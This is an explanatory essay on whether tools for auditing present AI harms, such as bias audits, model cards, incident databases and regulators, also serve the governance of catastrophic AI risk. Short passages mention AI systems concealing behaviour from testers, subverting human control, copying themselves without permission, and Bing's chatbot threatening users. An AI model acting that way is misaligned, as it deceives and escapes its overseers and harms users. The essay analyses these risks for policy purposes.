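# Algorithmic accountability tools and the governance of catastrophic AI risk

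## What is accountability infrastructure for AI, and who built it?

The shared-capacity claim is the view that preventing an AI catastrophe requires the same audits, documentation standards, incident reporting and regulators as dealing with the damage AI already does. The fuller version includes the claims that people working on discrimination, surveillance and similar harms built most of this infrastructure, and that donors who worry about catastrophe left a gap by neglecting it.

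The term "accountability infrastructure" comes from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI auditors and their tools. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, in which the forum can ask the agent for information about what it did, discuss the answer with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. His example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave twenty-five barons the right to question the king of England and to use force if he offered no redress.

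An audit checks a system or company against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the company. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, defines audits as evaluations that carry an expectation of accountability, which distinguishes them from tests a developer runs for its own purposes. In documentation, the makers of a model or dataset record its purpose, tests and known limits. Incident reporting collects failures after they happen, including near misses that could have harmed someone but didn't. All three produce information, and a regulator can demand information that a company would rather withhold and punish the company for what that information shows. How well it does so depends on its staff, expertise, budget, access and legal powers, which together make up regulator capacity.

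In this debate, present harms include biased hiring software, wrongful arrests after a false face match, and unsafe advice from a chatbot. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Discussion of it centres on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

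### Two research communities

Most research on AI's present harms is called AI ethics, and most research on catastrophe is called AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the origins of both fields. AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers mostly examine systems already in use, and they tend to look for the causes of failures in the institutions and historical inequities behind the data. AI safety goes back to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field a technical agenda by listing five engineering problems, including harmful side effects and the supervision of systems too complex for people to check easily. Safety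 researchers tend to trace failures to badly specified goals. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with where money and effort do the most good, has strongly influenced the field's priorities.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Many individuals contribute to both literatures, though. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both sides.

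*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field, excluding 19 whose full text was not available online. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. Many of the disengaged papers presumably don't discuss the other field because their subject didn't call for it, so these results are better evidence of separation than of hostility. The study also found that problems of transparency, reproducibility and weak governance recur in both literatures. This overlap makes the shared-capacity claim initially plausible, since audits, documentation and regulators are remedies for those problems.

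### Where the tools came from

The algorithm audit descends from a test for discrimination. Two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits. Kun recounts that Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 examining software in a similar way, with real or simulated users in place of the tenants.

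The best-known early audit is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published in 2016. COMPAS was a commercial product that scored criminal defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. As US attorney general, Eric Holder had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in such scores, but the commission had no study under way. An earlier review of 19 scoring methods had found few studies of their validity, often by the methods' own developers. The reporters therefore did their own study. They used a public-records request to get two years of scores for 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and matched the scores they could use against later criminal records.

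Among Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Reoffending rates among defendants with a medium or high score were much closer, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. An auditor who cares about wrongly flagged individuals will fail the product, but one who cares whether a given score means the same thing for everyone may pass it. The reporters had to choose their own criteria because nobody had set any. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a 2019 re-examination of the data, credits the investigation with helping to propel research into algorithmic fairness.

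Face analysis came next. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard sets of test photographs. They assembled a balanced set and used it to test three commercial products that guess a person's gender. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Documentation standards grew out of the same findings and were partly the work of the same people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that every dataset come with answers to questions about why it was made, who paid for it, what it contains, how the data was collected and whether the people in it consented. It cited the face-analysis results and a hiring system that Amazon had abandoned because it amplified gender bias. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues,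 2018) proposed a companion document of one or two pages for trained models, with test results broken down by group. One of its motivating cases was Joy Buolamwini's discovery, as a graduate student at MIT, that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face.

"Advocates" describes these people only loosely. The model-card proposal had nine authors, eight of whom gave Google addresses, and much of the datasheet work took place at Microsoft. But they were working on present harms, and there were few of them. Timnit Gebru co-wrote *Gender Shades* and both documentation proposals. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who also co-wrote the model-card paper, later led Mozilla's audit-tool project and worked on the study by Ojewale and colleagues.

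The AI Incident Database has more mixed origins. Sean McGregor, an engineer, began it in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose board seats are split between companies and civil-society groups. McGregor (2020) explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that he did so because companies kept making the same mistakes, since nobody kept a record of earlier ones. At the time, the database held more than 1,000 press and academic reports. Incident 1 was about YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos to children, and incident 3 was about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In another incident, software mistranslated a social-media post reading "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was arrested.

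McGregor meant the collection to cover both safety and fairness, and people working on safety contributed early. He thanked Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, for collecting incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's editors thanked Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute, for years of discussion. A second collection, AIAAIC, grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall kept for work on corporate reputation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies these two as the prominent databases that editors still maintain.

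Public agencies also worked on AI accountability, mostly without the power to punish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested companies' face-recognition algorithms. Canada's government made impact assessments central to its directive on automated decisions. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued guidance on auditing AI, and New York City passed a law on bias audits of hiring software. These efforts fell short of what other industries have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points to the US agencies that collect reports of aviation incidents, adverse drug reactions and dangerous consumer goods. He argues that software has never faced that sort of scrutiny and that governments have no tradition of tracking the harms its outputs cause.

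### Older roots

The history so far supports the claim about who built the documentation tools and the best-known early audits, but supports it less well for incident reporting. It also leaves out where the designs came from. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) dates standards for auditing computer systems to at least the 1990s. The paper takes its models from finance, where outside auditors see a company's internal records and keep them confidential, and from drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects manufacturers and publishes what it finds. Datasheets are named after the sheets that accompany electronic components. For model cards, Mitchell and colleagues drew on crash tests and a 1998 FDA rule that required drug companies to report trial results by age, race and gender.

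McGregor borrowed from the US aviation database and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. In the aviation database, an "accident" involves substantial damage or death, and an "incident" is an event that sharply raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out in time. (In AI, "incident" usually covers the harmful event itself.) The vulnerabilities list is a public register that by 2020 had given each of 141,076 software flaws and exposures a standard reference number. Air safety and computer security both deal with rare, severe failures. In that respect the designs are at least as relevant to catastrophic risk as to discrimination, and they belong to neither research community.

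The borrowing was also incomplete. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues complained that policy on algorithmic accountability had neglected lessons from older audit regimes, especially about including third parties.

By 2020 people concerned with advanced AI had taken up the same tools. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how an outsider could verify what an AI developer says about its own systems. The report had 59 authors, from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Partnership on AI and many universities. The list leans towards people who worry about advanced AI, but it includes others, such as JB Rubinovitz, who had already written about paying outsiders to find bias in AI systems. Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI was also an author, and McGregor thanked her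 the same year for sponsoring the incident database.

Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They also recommended "red team" exercises in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, payments to outsiders who report bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. They treated model cards and datasheets as a basis for audits, and observed that documentation had so far covered bias more than safety. Their report is good evidence that people in both communities wanted the same kinds of tool, but weaker evidence that the safety side had built any.

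### What auditors had, and what they lacked

Between August 2022 and September 2023, Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 AI audit tools, including software, checklists and guidebooks, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and universities.

| Stage of an audit | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
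|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Settle the criteria for the audit | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use access that the system's operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how the system behaves | 116 |
| Audit communication | Explain the results to a wider public | 2 |
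| Advocacy | Press for consequences | 13 |

The counts add up to slightly more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis account for 300 of that total, while the first and last stages of an audit, finding harms and holding companies accountable for them, account for only 58. Even the figure of 184 overstates the available tooling, since 75 of those tools were statements of principle or similar documents. The interviewees came from the research team's own networks and the searches were mainly in English, so the numbers describe the Western, publicly visible part of the field. A later talk on the same research, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, put the catalogue at over 400 tools and repeated the criticism that they concentrate on evaluation.

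Access to data was one of the problems practitioners raised most often. Companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access, so outside auditors depended on the firms they were examining. One auditor at a civil-society group wished for "something to force people to give me their data". Those who collected data without permission feared lawsuits or prosecution under the US computer-crime statute. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data that volunteers had donated. The company suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but withdrew the claim after the commission called it inaccurate.

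Some interviewees also found the existing templates too narrow and wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness. This evidence gives the shared-capacity claim mixed support, because a frontier developer's auditor would have the same trouble getting access, but many of the existing measurement tools were designed to find bias.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, found the same weakness at the end of the process. Over 65% regarded accountability, meaning a commitment from the audited party to fix the problems within a set time, as an unmet need. Only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

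### The laws

No tool can supply that commitment if a company refuses to give it, but legislation can require it. Four laws recur in the debate over frontier AI, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that those developers can use to show that they comply. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers and includes duties to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. McGregor notes that both laws require incidents to be reported to the authorities only in the most serious or safety-critical cases.

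New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any US state.

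## Why might both kinds of risk need the same infrastructure?

People worried about face recognition and hiring software had been asking for much the same things that the new frontier laws require. The shared-capacity claim offers an explanation, which runs in five steps:

1. Audits, documentation, incident reporting and regulators do jobs that don't depend on the kind of harm.
2. Governing frontier AI requires somebody to do those jobs.
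3. People working on present harms had already begun to do them.
4. Catastrophic-risk funders did not support that work.
5. As a result, frontier governance lacks capacity it would otherwise have.

This five-step argument is a reconstruction, and even the writers who come closest to it assert only some of the steps. Most argue that the jobs are the same and that frontier AI needs them done, and several add that people concerned with present harms have started on them. Very few mention funders, and a reader could accept every step before funders come in and reject the rest.

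### The reasons for sharing

Arnold and Toner (2024), both at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* while technology companies and investors were lobbying against any regulation. They thought that people who feared catastrophe and people who worked on present harms were helping the lobbyists by attacking each other, and they gave a detailed list of policies that could satisfy both camps.

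Arnold and Toner's list starts with expertise in government. Whatever risk it is regulating, a regulator needs staff who understand the technology well enough that companies can't outpace or manipulate them. The US agencies carrying out the October 2023 executive order on AI typically lacked money and staff with AI expertise, so Arnold and Toner recommended higher salaries, proper funding and faster hiring. They also wanted more investment in measurement. Companies could cherry-pick flattering results because the field had few standard metrics, and red-team exercises found problems but didn't produce reproducible figures.

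Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies buy at least some kinds of AI system only if a third-party auditor has certified them, which would give companies a reason to hire one. The government could also create an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies' accounts. Volunteers were already collecting reports of AI incidents, but Arnold and Toner thought that thorough tracking would require government money and powers of investigation. They wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, internal test results and risk-management practices. They also wanted the law to settle who pays when AI causes harm, since otherwise nobody has a strong incentive to make it safe. Liability can provide the sanction that Kun considers essential, though it isn't one of the four components of accountability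 infrastructure.

The argument for tracking incidents depends on today's failures revealing how more powerful systems might fail. Arnold and Toner expected them to, because many researchers think those systems will be larger versions of current ones or will at least share features with them. A record of past incidents will be less useful if advanced systems fail in ways that weaker ones can't, for instance by concealing what they are doing from testers.

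Jan Brauner and Alan Chan volunteered on a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The complaint they heard most often was that it distracted people from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they replied that both kinds of harm have the same root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. For example, an American health-care algorithm was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it discriminated against Black patients because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, and the health system had historically spent less on them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Their example was Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users.

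The health-care case is good evidence that the two kinds of risk share a cause, because safety researchers worry about the same mistake, a badly chosen stand-in for the real goal, in far more powerful systems. The remedies may still differ. A statistician with access to patient records could detect this fault by comparing how ill people were with how the algorithm ranked them. Audits have exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan hoped they could also catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves without permission. An auditor looking for such behavior has no comparable records to check. Brauner and Chan acknowledged that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

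The Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk group, endorsed two recommendations from the other camp, made by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The Center's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, supported keeping developers of general-purpose models legally liable for harm and having regulators scrutinise how companies build those models as well as how customers use them. The two groups' reasons only partly overlapped. Both saw that oversight of training data would help to combat bias, but the Center also hoped that it would prevent systems from learning the wrong goals and slow progress in AI capabilities, which campaigners against biased software do not necessarily want.

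Miles Brundage tried to avoid the question of which risks matter most by arguing, in *The Launch of AVERI* (January 2026), that audits of frontier developers make sense whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. These audits are outside checks of developers' safety and security claims, based on access to confidential information. Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 report on verifying developers' claims, co-founded the think tank AVERI to promote them. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies, he argued, and whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and protect people's credit-card details. If AI is more dangerous than those, giving it less scrutiny is even harder to justify.

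Brundage also asked several AI systems to estimate how much outside scrutiny different technologies had received over time. In these estimates, scrutiny usually either jumps after an accident that kills many people or rises slowly over decades. He told readers not to take the details too seriously. But if the general pattern is right, it is a reason to set up audits for catastrophic risk early rather than wait for the kind of accident they are meant to prevent.

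Two teams with opposite forecasts about AI agree on several policies. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and then transforms the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would have more ordinary effects. In November 2025, the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that governments need their own technical experts.

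But their predictions overlap mainly for the period before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. For systems beyond that point, the *AI 2027* team thinks solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, is extremely important because they expect other controls to fail. The two teams' dispute is also mostly about how fast and how far AI will progress, so their agreement is only indirect evidence about people who disagree over whether discrimination or extinction deserves more attention.

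A sceptic might still doubt that tools for today's systems could cope with far more capable ones. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, answered that safety engineering has always progressed in small steps, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. She recommended model cards for systems used where safety or rights are at stake, a confidential near-miss database like the one in aviation, and interdisciplinary bodies to audit models and publish warnings. But each plane crash killed a limited number of people, and investigators could study it before the next one. Learning from failure will work for catastrophic AI risk only if smaller failures come first and resemble the large one.

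### Four things that could be shared

"The same infrastructure" can mean at least four things, and the claim may be true of one and false of another.

| What is shared | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both kinds of risk require the same job | An outsider checks what a company says about its product |
| Method | The same technique works for both | A red team looks for biased answers and for help with weapons |
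| Institution | The same organisation or law handles both | One agency inspects hiring software and frontier models |
| Coalition | Groups with different motives support the same policy | A civil-rights group and a safety group back one disclosure bill |

The evidence is strongest for shared functions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model cards, system cards, incident reporting and transparency reports among its examples of ways to govern risks from general-purpose AI, though it adds that not every method will suit every developer. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2023), who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, supported compulsory incident reporting as a personal view.

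People who agree that AI incidents should be reported may still want different reporting systems. Muehlhauser would let a regulator keep many of the reports confidential, while Arnold and Toner called for a public system. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit a near miss and keeps dangerous details out of circulation. But a report that only officials can read does little to help someone an AI system has wrongly accused of fraud.

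The evidence on methods is more mixed. The best source is again Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who took their ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and many of their safety papers from the websites of research groups. They listed the risks and remedies that appeared in each field, and one of them then assigned each paper up to three categories.

Ethics and safety researchers both worry about weak governance, including poor international coordination and a lack of standards, but they tend to want governance for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly see it as a way to establish who is liable and hold them accountable, while safety researchers are often more concerned with making systems technically robust and reliable. Similarly, ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone responsible after a failure, while safety researchers want them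 to prevent the failure.

These differences affect the tools each field uses. Ethics researchers have developed audits to detect bias. Safety researchers often use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ethics research frequently involves the people affected by a system, while safety research almost never does. Safety researchers also study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics literature. Both fields use some of the same techniques, including red-teaming and autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to encode data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to look for bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find recognisable concepts inside it.

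The coder saw only titles and abstracts, so the study can show what researchers emphasise but not whether a tool from one field would work in the other. Only one person coded the papers, so borderline cases got no second opinion. Much of the work on AI law and governance appears outside the two conferences, which is a particular drawback for this question.

An institution can be useful for work on both kinds of risk even if the methods differ. An agency's power to demand documents, its hiring process and its complaints desk can all serve teams that run quite different tests. AVERI is a small example. Its staff includes Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database to cover both safety and fairness. But teams that share an institution also compete for its budget and its managers' attention.

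People can form a coalition around a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term borrowed from constitutional law. Such agreements are useful when a matter is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. Stix and Maas also describe the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. They offer nanotechnology as a cautionary example, because a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left the field caricatured and with less political influence than it might have had.

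Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, they thought, would be agreement on a vague principle, such as responsible development, when regulators need something like a certification scheme with named tests. AI coalitions also depend on few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics communities, so the departure of a few researchers could cut many of the links.

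### When one risk outranks the other

The most direct challenge to cooperation comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp accepted that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argued that this no longer works once one side treats extinction as categorically more important than present harms.

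Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticised longtermism, which they defined as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. In the version they criticised, the value of preventing extinction is its probability multiplied by the value of everyone who might ever live, so even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm limited to the present. They objected that these probabilities are less reliable than they look, because they come from surveys of expert opinion about something that has never happened. They also argued that cost-benefit analysis has no place for human rights, which they thought a large enough benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh, and that those who control the long-term narrative also control a lot of money. They concluded that real dialogue is impossible under these conditions because "one framework is designed to override the other".

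This is a serious problem for a shared institution. If a regulator has a hundred inspectors and its leaders rank extinction above everything else, few of those inspectors will look at hiring software. It is less of a problem for shared functions, because a legal right to inspect a company's records is useful to auditors whatever they are looking for. Not everyone who worries about catastrophe reasons this way, either. Brauner and Chan were concerned about the next few decades, and their argument would hold even if they counted only people alive today.

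Müller and Spielkamp also argued that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave governments too uncoordinated to deal with existential threats. They thought this path to collapse was about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they said the possible bias against such explanations needed empirical research. If they are right, protecting people from present harms also helps to prevent catastrophe, which favours the shared-capacity claim and gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to fund that protection.

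The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how a single instrument for both kinds of risk can rank some risks above others. Its third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess some risks and listed others as optional. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that discrimination and privacy were on the optional list, even though the AI Act itself gives them as examples of harm. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil-society groups warned that external assessors would examine only the risks that developers had selected. Lawmakers who had negotiated the act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary.

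The drafters had a practical reason, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. They thought that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it, so the companies that build products on the model should answer for violations of rights. The final code still leaves fundamental rights off its list of named systemic risks, which includes cyber attacks and the manipulation of human behaviour, but as a compromise it also requires developers to look for risks beyond the list. Both camps wanted outside assessment and transparency, and the draft provided for them, yet the groups concerned with rights stood to gain little from either, because agreeing to have audits doesn't settle what the auditors will look for.

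Roytburg and Miller describe two older complaints that make such fights more likely. People in AI ethics object that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that mostly affect marginalised groups. People in AI safety object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The second complaint applies less to accountability tools, since a datasheet or an error rate for each group is quite specific.

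### Different instruments

Catastrophic risk may also require measures that nobody working on present harms had begun to develop. Besides incident reporting and clearer liability, Muehlhauser proposed export controls on frontier models, security features in advanced chips, licences for large computing clusters and for the development of frontier models, strict information security and a way to shut down large clusters quickly. None of these additional measures developed from the bias audit or the datasheet. Information security, for example, is meant to stop people from stealing models, which an audit can't do even if it finds that a model is dangerous.

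This limits how far the shared-capacity claim can go, but most of the instruments would still rely on the shared components. A licensing office, for example, needs expert staff, a way to test the applicant's system and documents it can trust. Protecting secrets, however, makes outside scrutiny harder. Brundage describes a trade-off between transparency and security, and AVERI is looking for ways for an auditor to vouch for a company's internal tests without revealing the data.

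People who agree about audits disagree about other instruments. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they wrote that controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI, they argued, has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that tried to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would need ever more intrusive controls. They would rather invest in resilience, such as by strengthening the computer security of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. A coalition that includes Kapoor, Narayanan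 and Muehlhauser could campaign for audits and incident reporting, but would probably split over licences.

### Funders and the gap

The steps about money have the fewest defenders. Müller and Spielkamp come closest to defending them when they say that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources, citing Open Philanthropy's large grants for alignment research. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a handbook chapter on donors concerned with extreme risks from AI, says these donors focus unusually heavily on technical issues at the expense of social ones. Neither source claims that more money for bias audits or incident databases would have better prepared the world for a catastrophe.

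The writers who argue that both sides need the same tools say little about donors. Arnold and Toner don't discuss philanthropy, and Brauner and Chan want companies and governments to pay for more research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study and listed it as an open question. The reconstructed argument therefore combines the views of two groups. Those who think the tools are shared mostly don't blame the funders, while AlgorithmWatch criticises the funders' priorities but doubts that the two agendas can work together as things stand. AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, so catastrophic-risk funders did not ignore auditing altogether.

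There is better evidence that a gap exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 40% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for testing and auditing AI safety, and that only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave seven of them zero for internal auditing of how they manage AI risk.

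These figures don't show the cause, and there are other possible explanations. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the weakness of the American state, where veto points and procedures that have built up over decades make it hard to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies. They point out that even transparency and auditing, which both sides of their debate support, had produced no concrete federal action. A shortage of grants also can't explain much about the companies, since a large AI developer can pay for its own internal auditors. At most, donors could have funded more outside pressure, which might have persuaded the developer to hire them.

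## Did audits for bias hold companies to account?

The best evidence that outside pressure can change an AI product comes from face analysis. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a balanced set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. They didn't need the companies' permission, because any customer could have sent in the same photographs.

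Each product guessed the person's gender correctly for more than 87% of the portraits overall, but even the best of them was wrong about more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women, a problem that averages would have hidden.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. By then, all three original companies had released new versions of their systems.

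| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that the first audit named had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the follow-up, did about as badly as the others had at the start. That suggests that naming companies worked, though five companies are a small sample and nobody knows how those two had performed a year earlier. The follow-up also reused the original photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to this test. Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what its police customers wanted.

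In June 2020 IBM left the general face-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police. This happened during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. Ojewale and colleagues similarly report that the early outside audits of face recognition and criminal risk scores fuelled advocacy, which sometimes led companies to change their products, but that other audits have failed to hold anyone accountable. These auditors could only embarrass companies, which works best when a company has a public reputation and a fault it can fix cheaply.

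### Auditing from the inside

Buolamwini and Gebru could only test products that were already on the market, and they couldn't see how the companies had built them. A company's own staff can test a product before its release and see how it is built. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development and ends before launch.

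The audit has five stages. The first is scoping, when the auditors establish what the product is for, compare that purpose with the company's stated principles and consider whom it might harm. In the second, they identify the people who are building the product or will be affected by it, and interview staff about how they made their decisions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety engineering that lists the ways a system could fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity. In the third, they collect documents, including model cards and datasheets, and note which ones are missing. In the fourth, they test the system, for instance by trying inputs designed to make it fail. In the last stage, reflection, they weigh the results against the company's principles, agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, and file everything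 in a design history, a record of the kind medical device makers keep. Managers can then decide whether to launch.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit process with an imaginary company, so their paper explains how an audit could work but not whether one has ever stopped a harmful product. The auditors have no way to overrule their employer. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors get better access and more cooperation than outsiders, but warn that their audits can give false assurance. Internal audits can also make it harder to obtain stronger remedies, such as banning a system or forcing a company to give up what it gained from one.

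### New York's bias-audit law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses certain kinds of software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have it independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the software. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

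The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the software selects most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 40 men and 24 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. Here the software would have to pass 32 women to reach 0.80.

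The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other threshold. An employer whose software scored 0.60 would comply with the law by publishing the figure, even if the employer changed nothing. It could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

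The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email or put their audits where the students didn't look. The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which if anything would have raised the numbers.

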